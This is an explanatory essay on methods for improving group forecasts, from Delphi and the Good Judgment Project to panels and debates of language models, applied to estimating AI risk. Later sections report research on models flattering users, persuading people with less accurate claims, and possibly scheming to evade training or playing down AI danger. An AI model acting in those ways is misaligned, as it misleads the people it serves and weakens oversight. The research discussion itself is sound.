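In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) report a much larger experiment with the audience at a live event. First, 5,180 people had 20 seconds per question to write down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

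The main comparison covers 280 groups whose members all gave usable answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. Answering the questions a second time can't explain this, because on the questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's second answers reduced the error by less than 3%.

Discussion made the members of each group more alike, as seeing one another's answers had in Zurich, but different groups moved in different directions, so averaging across groups kept some of the diversity lost within each group. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everybody's first answers. However, a single group's agreed answer was not significantly more accurate than the average of its members' first answers.

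An institute that debates AI risk until its staff agree has produced one such answer, and it would need to combine it with the answers of several other institutes to get the benefit. The groups in the auditorium also debated separately, whereas institutes that work on AI read one another's reports and may share errors.

### Why the experiments disagree

Unlike the students in Zurich, who could exchange only numbers, the groups in the auditorium could give reasons, and they apparently did. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules the groups might have used, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and the groups' real answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. In a smaller repetition with 100 people, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" higher than any other description of their procedure, with an average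 of 7.7 out of 10. People aren't always good at reporting how they reached a decision, but the simulation results are consistent with what these participants reported.

How well a group does also depends on how its members' first guesses are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that a network's structure alone isn't enough to predict its effect. When most guesses are low and a few are enormous, a group in which a few people have most of the influence may do better than a group of equals. In Zurich, for example, the plain average was closer to the truth than a student's own first guess only 21% of the time, so copying a random student would usually have been better than copying the average.

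Some questions have a wrong answer that most people find convincing. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory tests with such questions, in which groups easily settled on the wrong answer even though anyone could have worked out the right one by logic. People who admitted at the start that they were unsure learned more from the others than people who were confidently wrong. If AI risk is such a question, more communication may spread the mistake, and neither side can tell from its own perspective whether its answer is the convincing but wrong one.

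Organizers can also try to design the network that determines which participants see each other's estimates. *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making* (Burton, 2024) tested algorithms that keep changing this network, though only as a proof of concept.

### Delphi and IDEA

Long before these experiments, researchers at RAND had designed a procedure to get the benefits of exchange without the social pressure. They developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A typical Delphi exercise runs as follows:

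1. An organizer sends the questions to a panel of experts, who don't meet.
2. Each expert answers privately and often gives reasons.
3. The organizer sends everyone an anonymous summary, such as the median and the range, sometimes with the reasons behind unusual answers.
4. The experts revise their answers, and the organizer repeats the last step until the answers stop changing much.
5. The organizer reports the median of the final round.

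Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to the most senior expert, and easier for them to change their minds without embarrassment.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experimental tests of Delphi groups in 2001. The groups were more accurate than the plain average of separate estimates in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and equal in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, lost in one and tied in two. These counts don't show how large the gains were, and the plain average is harder to beat than it sounds. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites a later experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which people who received either statistics or arguments from others became more accurate than people who received nothing.

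Researchers still disagree about how tightly an organizer needs to control the exchange. Some experiments favor mediated procedures such as Delphi, some favor open discussion, and others favor having people answer independently. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) tries to reconcile these results. In *Networked crowds*, a version of Delphi failed on tricky questions, which is a reason for caution about Delphi in particular.

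The IDEA protocol, which Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and other researchers in Australia developed, adds a real discussion between two private estimates. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each participant investigates the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. For quantities, participants also say how sure they are that the truth lies in their range.
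2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates and reasons without names.
3. The group discusses why the estimates differ, shares evidence and clears up any ambiguity in the question. Nobody has to agree.
4. Each participant privately makes a second estimate.
5. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

Suppose a group is estimating the chance that a company will report a serious AI accident next year. One member says 80% and another says 10%. When they discuss it, they may discover that the first was counting any accident in the news and the second only accidents that killed someone. Averaging their first answers to 45% would have hidden the misunderstanding.

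Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 with 76 people randomly assigned to eight groups. The participants estimated 14 quantities and events on the Great Barrier Reef whose true values became known later. The groups' pooled answers were almost always more accurate than those of individual members, and the second estimates were more accurate than the first. Since every group followed the protocol, the trial can't separate the effect of discussion from that of estimating a second time. The auditorium result suggests that estimating again without discussion improves accuracy little, but those participants had only 20 seconds.

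### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA's tournament tested the effect of communication on forecasts of real events. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes experiments that the project ran during the tournament's first two years. The volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, and most were American men. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012, and could update their probabilities until each question closed.

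In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to probability training, scenario training or no training. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in a team of up to 25. A further group traded in a prediction market. Team members discussed their reasons on a website, but each made their own forecasts. In Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*, Mellers stresses that team members could submit these forecasts anonymously, which she thinks protected dissent.

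People who saw others' forecasts did better than people who worked alone, and people in teams did better still. In the second year the project kept probability training and teams, and added tracking, which put the best forecasters together. The top 60 forecasters from the first year, about 2% of the total, formed five teams of twelve and were called superforecasters.

The table gives the second year's average Brier scores for forecasts made at different points while a question was open. It includes only questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.50.

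| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training alone lowered the score by about 8%, working in a team by 18%, and the two together by 28%. Superforecasters' scores were about half those of untrained people who worked alone. These raw figures are only a guide, because people chose which questions to answer. When Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, training and teams still helped.

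Team members received extra training in how to explain forecasts and criticize them constructively, so the experiment doesn't show that teams without this training would do as well. Members who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

Mellers and colleagues go too far in thinking the results refute the case for keeping forecasters independent, because the scores in the table are averages of individuals' scores. That case is mainly about the accuracy of the average forecast, which may not improve even when individuals improve a great deal, as the example of three people guessing around 100 shows. The project tested the accuracy of the average more directly when it compared teams with markets.

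Tracking produced the largest difference but was tested with the weakest design, because Mellers and colleagues chose the superforecasters for their forecasting records. If those records had been luck, the superforecasters' scores would have fallen back toward the average the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that the scores held up for two years in a row, so the superforecasters had real skill. But they also had better teammates and more status, and they worked harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. To measure what the elite teams added, the project would have had to randomly assign some of the top 60 to ordinary teams.

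A safety organization could copy this approach by scoring its staff on short-run questions and listening more to those who do well. This helps with AI risk only if skill at forecasting short-run politics carries over to AI. For near-term questions, we can check this against the superforecasters' record on AI, covered in the next section.

### What the training taught

In *Developing expert political judgment*, Welton Chang, Mellers, Tetlock and a colleague followed the training over all four years. The training never took more than an hour. It taught forecasters to take the outside view by starting from comparison classes, average independent estimates, use statistical models where these existed, update on new evidence, and watch for common biases such as overconfidence. Later versions added advice on political analysis, such as finding out who holds power and what they want.

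A comparison class can help analysts check a confident judgment, such as the one that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Chang and colleagues calculate that about 13% of the world's countries, and about 17% of those in the Middle East, had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or were suspected of having them. Analysts might have had good reasons to give a much higher probability for Iraq, but the wide gap between those figures and near certainty should have made them check their reasons. Chang and colleagues found no record that analysts considered this gap.

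Trained forecasters had Brier scores 10% lower than untrained forecasters in the first year, 12% lower in the second, 6% lower in the third and 7% lower in the fourth. In these figures, scenario training, which taught people to imagine different futures and question their assumptions, did slightly better than probability training, at 11%. Mellers and colleagues had found probability training more effective. The two analyses counted different people because Chang and colleagues excluded anyone who had answered 30 or fewer questions.

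It isn't clear which part of the training worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that used comparison classes had a better average score (0.17) than all forecasts with a box ticked (0.42). But comparison classes are easiest to find for routine events, which are also easier to forecast, so the better score may partly reflect easier questions. Forecasts marked "post-mortem analysis" scored much worse (1.04), which Chang and colleagues explain by noting that people usually carry out a post-mortem because a forecast has gone wrong.

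Volunteers who returned for another year without training were no more accurate than newcomers, even though they had seen their own scores. People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate in every year. According to Mellers and colleagues, early forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time, while those made near the end of a question were right about 90% of the time. Many people had evidently become certain early and not updated their forecasts.

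The evidence is mixed on whether open-minded people forecast better. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts from the first two years, lists open-mindedness among the main predictors of accuracy, along with intelligence and political knowledge. But Chang and colleagues found no reliable effect of open-mindedness in any of the four years. Scores on tests of numeracy and of the habit of checking one's first answer did predict accuracy every year.

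### Prediction markets and polls

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 75% likely expects to gain 15 cents by buying it. Her purchase pushes the price up, so economists treat the price as the market's probability. In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly and receive Brier scores, and the organizer combines their forecasts.

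Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people in the Good Judgment Project to prediction markets or polls and collected forecasts on 261 events over two years. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the markets when the organizers combined the forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and corrected the combined forecast for its typical errors. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

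This is better evidence for teams than the individual scores, because Atanasov and colleagues scored the combined forecasts. Teams may beat traders partly because teammates gain by sharing what they know, while traders profit by acting on it first. The result also matters for AI because most of the important questions there take a long time to resolve. A trader who buys a contract on an event in 2050 ties up her money for decades, so she has little reason to correct a slightly wrong price.

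### Bias, information and noise

A method could make forecasts more accurate by reducing bias, adding information or reducing noise. Suppose half the events Vera forecasts happen, but her probabilities average 60%. Her forecasts are biased because they are too high overall. They still contain some information if she gives an average of 70% to events that happen and 50% to events that don't. They are noisy if her probabilities for very similar events jump between 40% and 90% depending on which article she read that morning.

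*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that estimates all three from people's forecasts and the outcomes, and applies it to the Good Judgment Project. Training, teams and tracking each improved forecasts more by reducing noise than by reducing bias. This was surprising because the project had designed the training largely to reduce bias. Nobody can observe noise directly, so the exact split depends on the model's assumptions.

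Averaging many forecasts also removes noise, even when the forecasters are untrained. The best-tested methods may therefore help a lone forecaster or a panel of five more than they help a panel of several hundred. Averaging can't remove a bias that the whole group shares, which is the main problem critics suspect in both the concerned and the skeptical camps. On Satopää and colleagues' figures, the best-tested methods are also less good at removing bias than at removing noise.

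### Combining forecasts

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average them, but one wild answer can ruin an average. The Zurich students' guesses about Swiss crime show how badly this can go:

| | True value | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murders in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 170 |
| Assaults in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 4,000 |

The median doesn't depend on how far out the extreme answers are. It was still less than half the true number of assaults, because most of the students guessed too low.

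The choice between average and median matters just as much for small probabilities. Suppose five people put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 40%. The average is 8.7% and the median is 1%. The average mostly reflects the estimate of the person who said 40%, while the median is unaffected by how high her estimate is. Which is right depends on whether she knows something the others don't, and no formula can settle that.

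An organizer can also give more weight to people with better records. Mellers and colleagues' most accurate formula did this, and it also gave more weight to recent forecasts. Where nobody has a record, *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes giving more weight to people who change their estimates less after seeing others', on the theory that those who know more will move less. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven rules, including one of this kind, and it did worse than letting the groups talk. For AI risk, such a rule would also give more weight to stubborn people.

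The third element of the Good Judgment Project's formula was extremizing, which moves the combined probability further from 50%. If three forecasters start at even odds and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies 70%, their average is 70%. But a person who had all three clues would multiply the 7 to 3 odds from each and get 343 to 27, or 93%. Each forecaster's caution was justified by what she knew, but the average is too cautious for the group because it doesn't account for their combined evidence.

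To extremize a forecast, one converts the probability *p* to odds and raises the odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}$$

With *a* = 2.5, a combined forecast of 70% becomes about 89%, because its odds rise from 2.33 to 8.3. Organizers choose the value of *a* that would have worked best on earlier questions.

Extremizing makes forecasts less accurate when the forecasters have the same evidence. If the three forecasters had all read the same article, 70% would already be the right answer. Stating 89% for events that happen 70% of the time raises the expected Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, from 0.21 to about 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. If the events instead happen 89% of the time, stating 89% rather than 70% lowers the score from about 0.13 to 0.10. People who have already pooled their evidence in a discussion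 should need less extremizing than people who worked alone.

Extremizing is riskier still for rare events, because the formula treats 50% as the starting probability for someone with no evidence. If a panel's combined estimate of an AI catastrophe is 3%, the formula with *a* = 2.5 turns it into about 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000. But if a person with no specific evidence ought to start at 1%, the panel's evidence has raised the probability, and extremizing should raise it further. Applying the same power to the change in the odds then gives about 14%. The two results differ by a factor of more than 800, and choosing between them requires knowing the right starting point, which is much of what people disagree about.

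### How far the results reach

Mellers and colleagues' questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Even over these periods, accuracy fell quickly as people forecast further ahead. For forecasts made in the first week of a question, untrained people working alone scored 0.46 (lower is better), hardly better than the 0.50 they would have got on yes-or-no questions by always answering 50%. A forecast about AI in 2100 covers a period about 65 times as long as the longest of these questions.

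Most of the questions also had usable base rates. In September 2011, the project asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such confrontations had occurred in earlier four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the months passed without one. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, about what someone would get by forecasting 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone scored slightly better, at 1.31.

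A bad forecast on one of the 199 questions did little harm to the trained teams' record, and they could use the other 198 to learn whether they were generally overconfident. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no agreed base rate and no series of similar questions.

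## Experiments with language models as critics and forecasters

A group that can't find a sincere dissenter could use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as a critic. A model has no job to risk by objecting, and it can criticize a hundred drafts in an afternoon. Models can also make forecasts, so researchers can use hundreds of real questions to test whether exchanging criticism makes forecasts more accurate. Almost no one has tested devil's advocates or premortems this way.

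### Models that read one another's reasons

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The models' training data ended before the questions appeared. Three models forecast each question separately. Each then read all three forecasts, with the reasons for them, and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one model. Group members had either the same background facts or different ones.

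The table gives each group's log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.69.

| Group | Background facts | Before | After | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
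| Three copies | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Three copies | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

The mixed groups improved by about 4%. With the same facts, this was equivalent to raising the typical probability they gave to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Only this result was statistically significant, and it would narrowly miss the stricter threshold often used for four simultaneous tests. Comparing mixed groups directly with groups of copies is more convincing. With the same facts, the mixed groups' scores improved by 0.020 and the copies' scores worsened by 0.020, a gap about 2.5 times its standard error. The copies also looked at each question twice, so a second look can't explain the mixed groups' gain.

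Schneider and Schramm expected the models to benefit from pooling different facts, as people do when they solve a hidden profile. A model had summarized these facts from comments on Metaculus, but they didn't significantly improve even the first forecasts. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether models pool information well.

### A chat room and a betting market

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models (one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) in a simulated chat room and told them to try to reach consensus. Messages averaged seven words, and a conversation could last up to ten rounds.

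The models first estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar, from 14 photographs. A group's averaged first guesses were typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and its agreed answer by a factor of about 2.5. Seeing the other models' numbers without discussion also helped, but less. Discussion also brought the models closer to human reviewers' verdicts on 100 conference papers and helped them spot hidden misbehavior in records of an AI agent's work.

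In the forecasting study, the models predicted the winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches of the 2026 football World Cup. They were given only the teams' names, and their training had ended before the draw. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues recorded the prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, just before each round. They scored each forecast on the probability it gave to the market's favorite.

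The average of the groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of the separate forecasts in 31 of the 44 events. This count is better evidence than the study's p-values, some as small as 10⁻⁸³, which come from comparing thousands of random resamples of the same answers. The agreed forecasts were also statistically indistinguishable from the market's. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues regard this as evidence that the two were equally accurate, but 44 events are too few to establish that. Their best estimate slightly favors the market, and their data are compatible with a moderate advantage for it. Favorites won 35 of the 44 events, so a forecaster who knew which teams were strong could do well without following the news.

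A single model often did better than the mixed group. Google's model beat the group on the jar and football tasks, and Anthropic's beat it on the conference paper task. Nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best at which task, so a mixed group is a reasonable choice for a new kind of question. If people can first score the models on similar questions, they may do better to use only the best one.

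### Why copies of one model add little

Copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in this study either, though Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested them only on the jars and the papers. A model chooses its words partly at random, so its copies give slightly different answers. Averaging those answers removes much of this randomness without any discussion, and the remaining error is mostly shared by all the copies. If their errors correlate at 0.9, three copies are worth about 1.07 independent forecasters under the formula for overlapping opinions.

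Suppose a model is forecasting whether a parliament will pass a bill by June, and it overlooks that the parliament doesn't sit in May. Its copies will probably overlook this too, and each will then read two more explanations that leave it out. A different model might mention it.

Models from different companies also share errors, because they learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A panel of models from different companies may therefore become less useful as models improve.

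### Models that assist people

In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. The researchers instructed one group's model to follow superforecasters' methods and another group's to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a weaker model that didn't offer probabilities. Both stronger models improved people's accuracy by 24 to 28% compared with the control group.

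Oddly, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one, although the good one looked better once the researchers excluded one unusual question. People may also have gained from having to discuss the questions, whatever the advice. Both assistants are now several generations old, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest.

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast on each question, which improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28%. Averaging the human and model forecasts worked even better. A group that wants a model's forecast may therefore do well to get it without showing the model the human forecast, then average the two.

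Language models can also help opponents agree on a test. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute between two camps of psychologists over how people judge the share of minority faces in a display. The camps agreed that people might overestimate the share, but disagreed about whether people overestimate it more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models extracted and organized each camp's claims and proposed first drafts of experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. People did overestimate more when the faces belonged to a local minority, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

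Mellers and colleagues point out that they didn't compare this with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so nobody knows how much the models contributed. The camps might have converged just as much after designing the experiments themselves. The models may be most useful for starting these collaborations, since sorting out who claims what is a lot of work, and busy opponents have little reason to do it.

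### A panel of models on a safety argument

A developer can write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim such as "releasing this model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) regard writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the developer usually wants to show that the system is safe. They recommend that challengers look for flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. They used a panel of language models to estimate how likely some of the possible flaws were to be real.

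The panel used a version of the Delphi method, with up to five rounds and 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

On 100 Metaculus questions, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. But its probabilities were also less extreme, so the better calibration doesn't show that they were more informative.

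Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight doubts concerning a cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the doubts that serious attacks may stay undisclosed (69%) and that developers have incentives not to shut a system down (67%). When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. They count this consistency in the method's favor, but a biased method can also give consistent answers. Because all the panelists were the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates were accurate.

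The exercise still shows how hard such an argument is to make. To be 95% confident in a fragment of the safety case with seven independent parts, a developer must be about 99.3% confident in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Even if the panel's figures are far too high, the developer would have to resolve any doubts near that size before reaching 95% confidence.

### Debate before a less-informed judge

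Models can also argue against each other while a person decides who is right. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave judges two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read. Two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, and could support their arguments with quotations the judge knew were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

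Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The true answer was apparently easier to argue for because the story contained better quotations supporting it. Copies of one model could be useful here because both debaters had access to the story and the judge did not. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when only the debaters had the text, judges reliably did better with debate than on their own. Results on other tasks were mixed.

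In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people who already had opinions about COVID-19 to judge claims about it after either a debate between two models or a conversation with a single model that argued one side. Debate made them about 10% more accurate overall. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream beliefs but only about 5% for skeptics, who had the most to correct. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that a weaker model may be a poor substitute for a human judge.

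Checking quotations can't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because no text contains the answer. Debate between models should work better on the smaller factual disputes within that question, such as whether a paper's results support its conclusion. A reader with little time could have two models argue about such a dispute, then check the passages they cite.

### How model forecasters compare with the best people

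The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions drawn from statistical series, prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The questions so far aren't enough to tell these systems and superforecasters apart, and the superforecasters may still be somewhat better.

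The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) lists objections that superforecasters raised before the July result. They said that many of the questions favor systems that can process a lot of data, and that with enough entrants, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says its comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

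In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous critic Dominus (2026) raised a subtler problem, which is that forecasters can see the current market price on market questions. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 did worse than this price, and that none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Two forecasters who both stay near the market price will get similar scores, and when the market is wrong they will usually be wrong together.

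Metaculus avoids the outdated comparison by having people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 systems did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

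An AI system also won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the questions covered only four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such contests to exhibition matches, though he now thinks the systems are close to human performance. The best systems and the best people now perform about equally well on questions that resolve within a few months.

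### Flattery and persuasion

A model that forecasts accurately can still be a poor critic if it tells people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked models for feedback on arguments. The models were more positive when users said they liked the argument and more negative when users said they disliked it. A team that asks a model to review "our" case for or against AI risk may therefore get a milder review than the case deserves. The team could present the case as a stranger's, or also ask for a review of the opposite case and compare the two reviews.

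A model can also move people toward a false belief. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could out-persuade champion debaters.

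Khan and colleagues found that persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which seems to conflict with this result. The reason may be that each of their debaters faced an equally skilled opponent who had access to the same story, while the people in Britain each talked to one model. If everyone at an institute consults the same persuasive model, they may come to agree and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

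### When the subject is AI

A company that trains a model can influence what the model says about the company's products. The company might want the model to be reassuring, or to make the technology sound powerful, and either preference could affect the model's answers even if nobody intended it. Combining models from several companies doesn't fully solve this, because the companies share many of the same interests. A model is therefore harder to accept as a neutral party in a dispute about AI than in one about faces.

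Barrett and colleagues' panel shows how hard it is to detect such a bias. The only doubt it rated unlikely, at 19%, was that models might scheme and evade the training meant to reveal their abilities. That estimate may have been sensible, since the other doubts mostly concerned common human and organizational failings. But a model whose training had taught it to play down the danger from models could have given the same estimate. One could test for this by asking the panel about similar claims in another industry, such as whether staff at a chemical plant deceive inspectors, though no comparison would be exact.

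Forecasts about AI have also been worse than forecasts in general. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous unsolved Millennium Problems that year. He also reports the possible defense that AI abilities in different areas rise together, so many misses may amount to one large mistake. Either way, a group can't correct its own underestimate by consulting a model that makes the same one.

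Telling the model to disagree doesn't seem to help either. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a forecasting model asked to adopt the view that AI will advance very fast just gives higher probabilities on every AI question, without working out what would follow. The model dissents as assigned but doesn't supply the new arguments that make dissent useful. A group would probably get more from asking the model which evidence its report leaves out, because members can then look up that evidence and judge it themselves.

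## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and its first scores

The Good Judgment Project tested teams and selected forecasters on questions that resolved within about a year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, tried the same combination on human extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October and had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or catastrophic risk in general. (Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, gives these two numbers the other way round in her introduction, but her tables show 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.)

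Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
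3. The organizers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team read other teams' forecasts and reasons, and its members made their final forecasts.

The design follows much of the advice from laboratory research, because participants record their impressions independently in the first stage and meet real dissenters in the third.

The organizers rewarded accuracy in two ways, according to Clancy (2024) in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. They promised prizes for the best forecasts on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030, and for some questions they also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. They gave further prizes for written reasons that helped others forecast better. Participants wrote more than five million words, by Karger's estimate.

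### What each group believed

The table gives each group's median forecast for AI at the end of the tournament. A catastrophe here means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it reduces the population below 5,000. About 30 AI experts answered.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
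| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger infers from this near agreement that experts don't exaggerate every small risk. Natural disasters have left a long record, so both groups could take the outside view and get similar answers, but they couldn't do that for AI.

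The experts and superforecasters also agreed fairly well on how capable AI would become. The experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected it by 2060. They disagreed more about how such systems would affect the world. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

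In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked people to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, but the two figures may not be comparable. The tournament had asked about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question, as she quotes it, did not name a cause. The superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% during the tournament. On the same assumption about AGI, the AI experts answered 6%, which the tournament's experts as a whole had also given for all causes. Some people probably took the follow-up question to be about AI, but assuming AGI may have hardly changed anyone's estimate.

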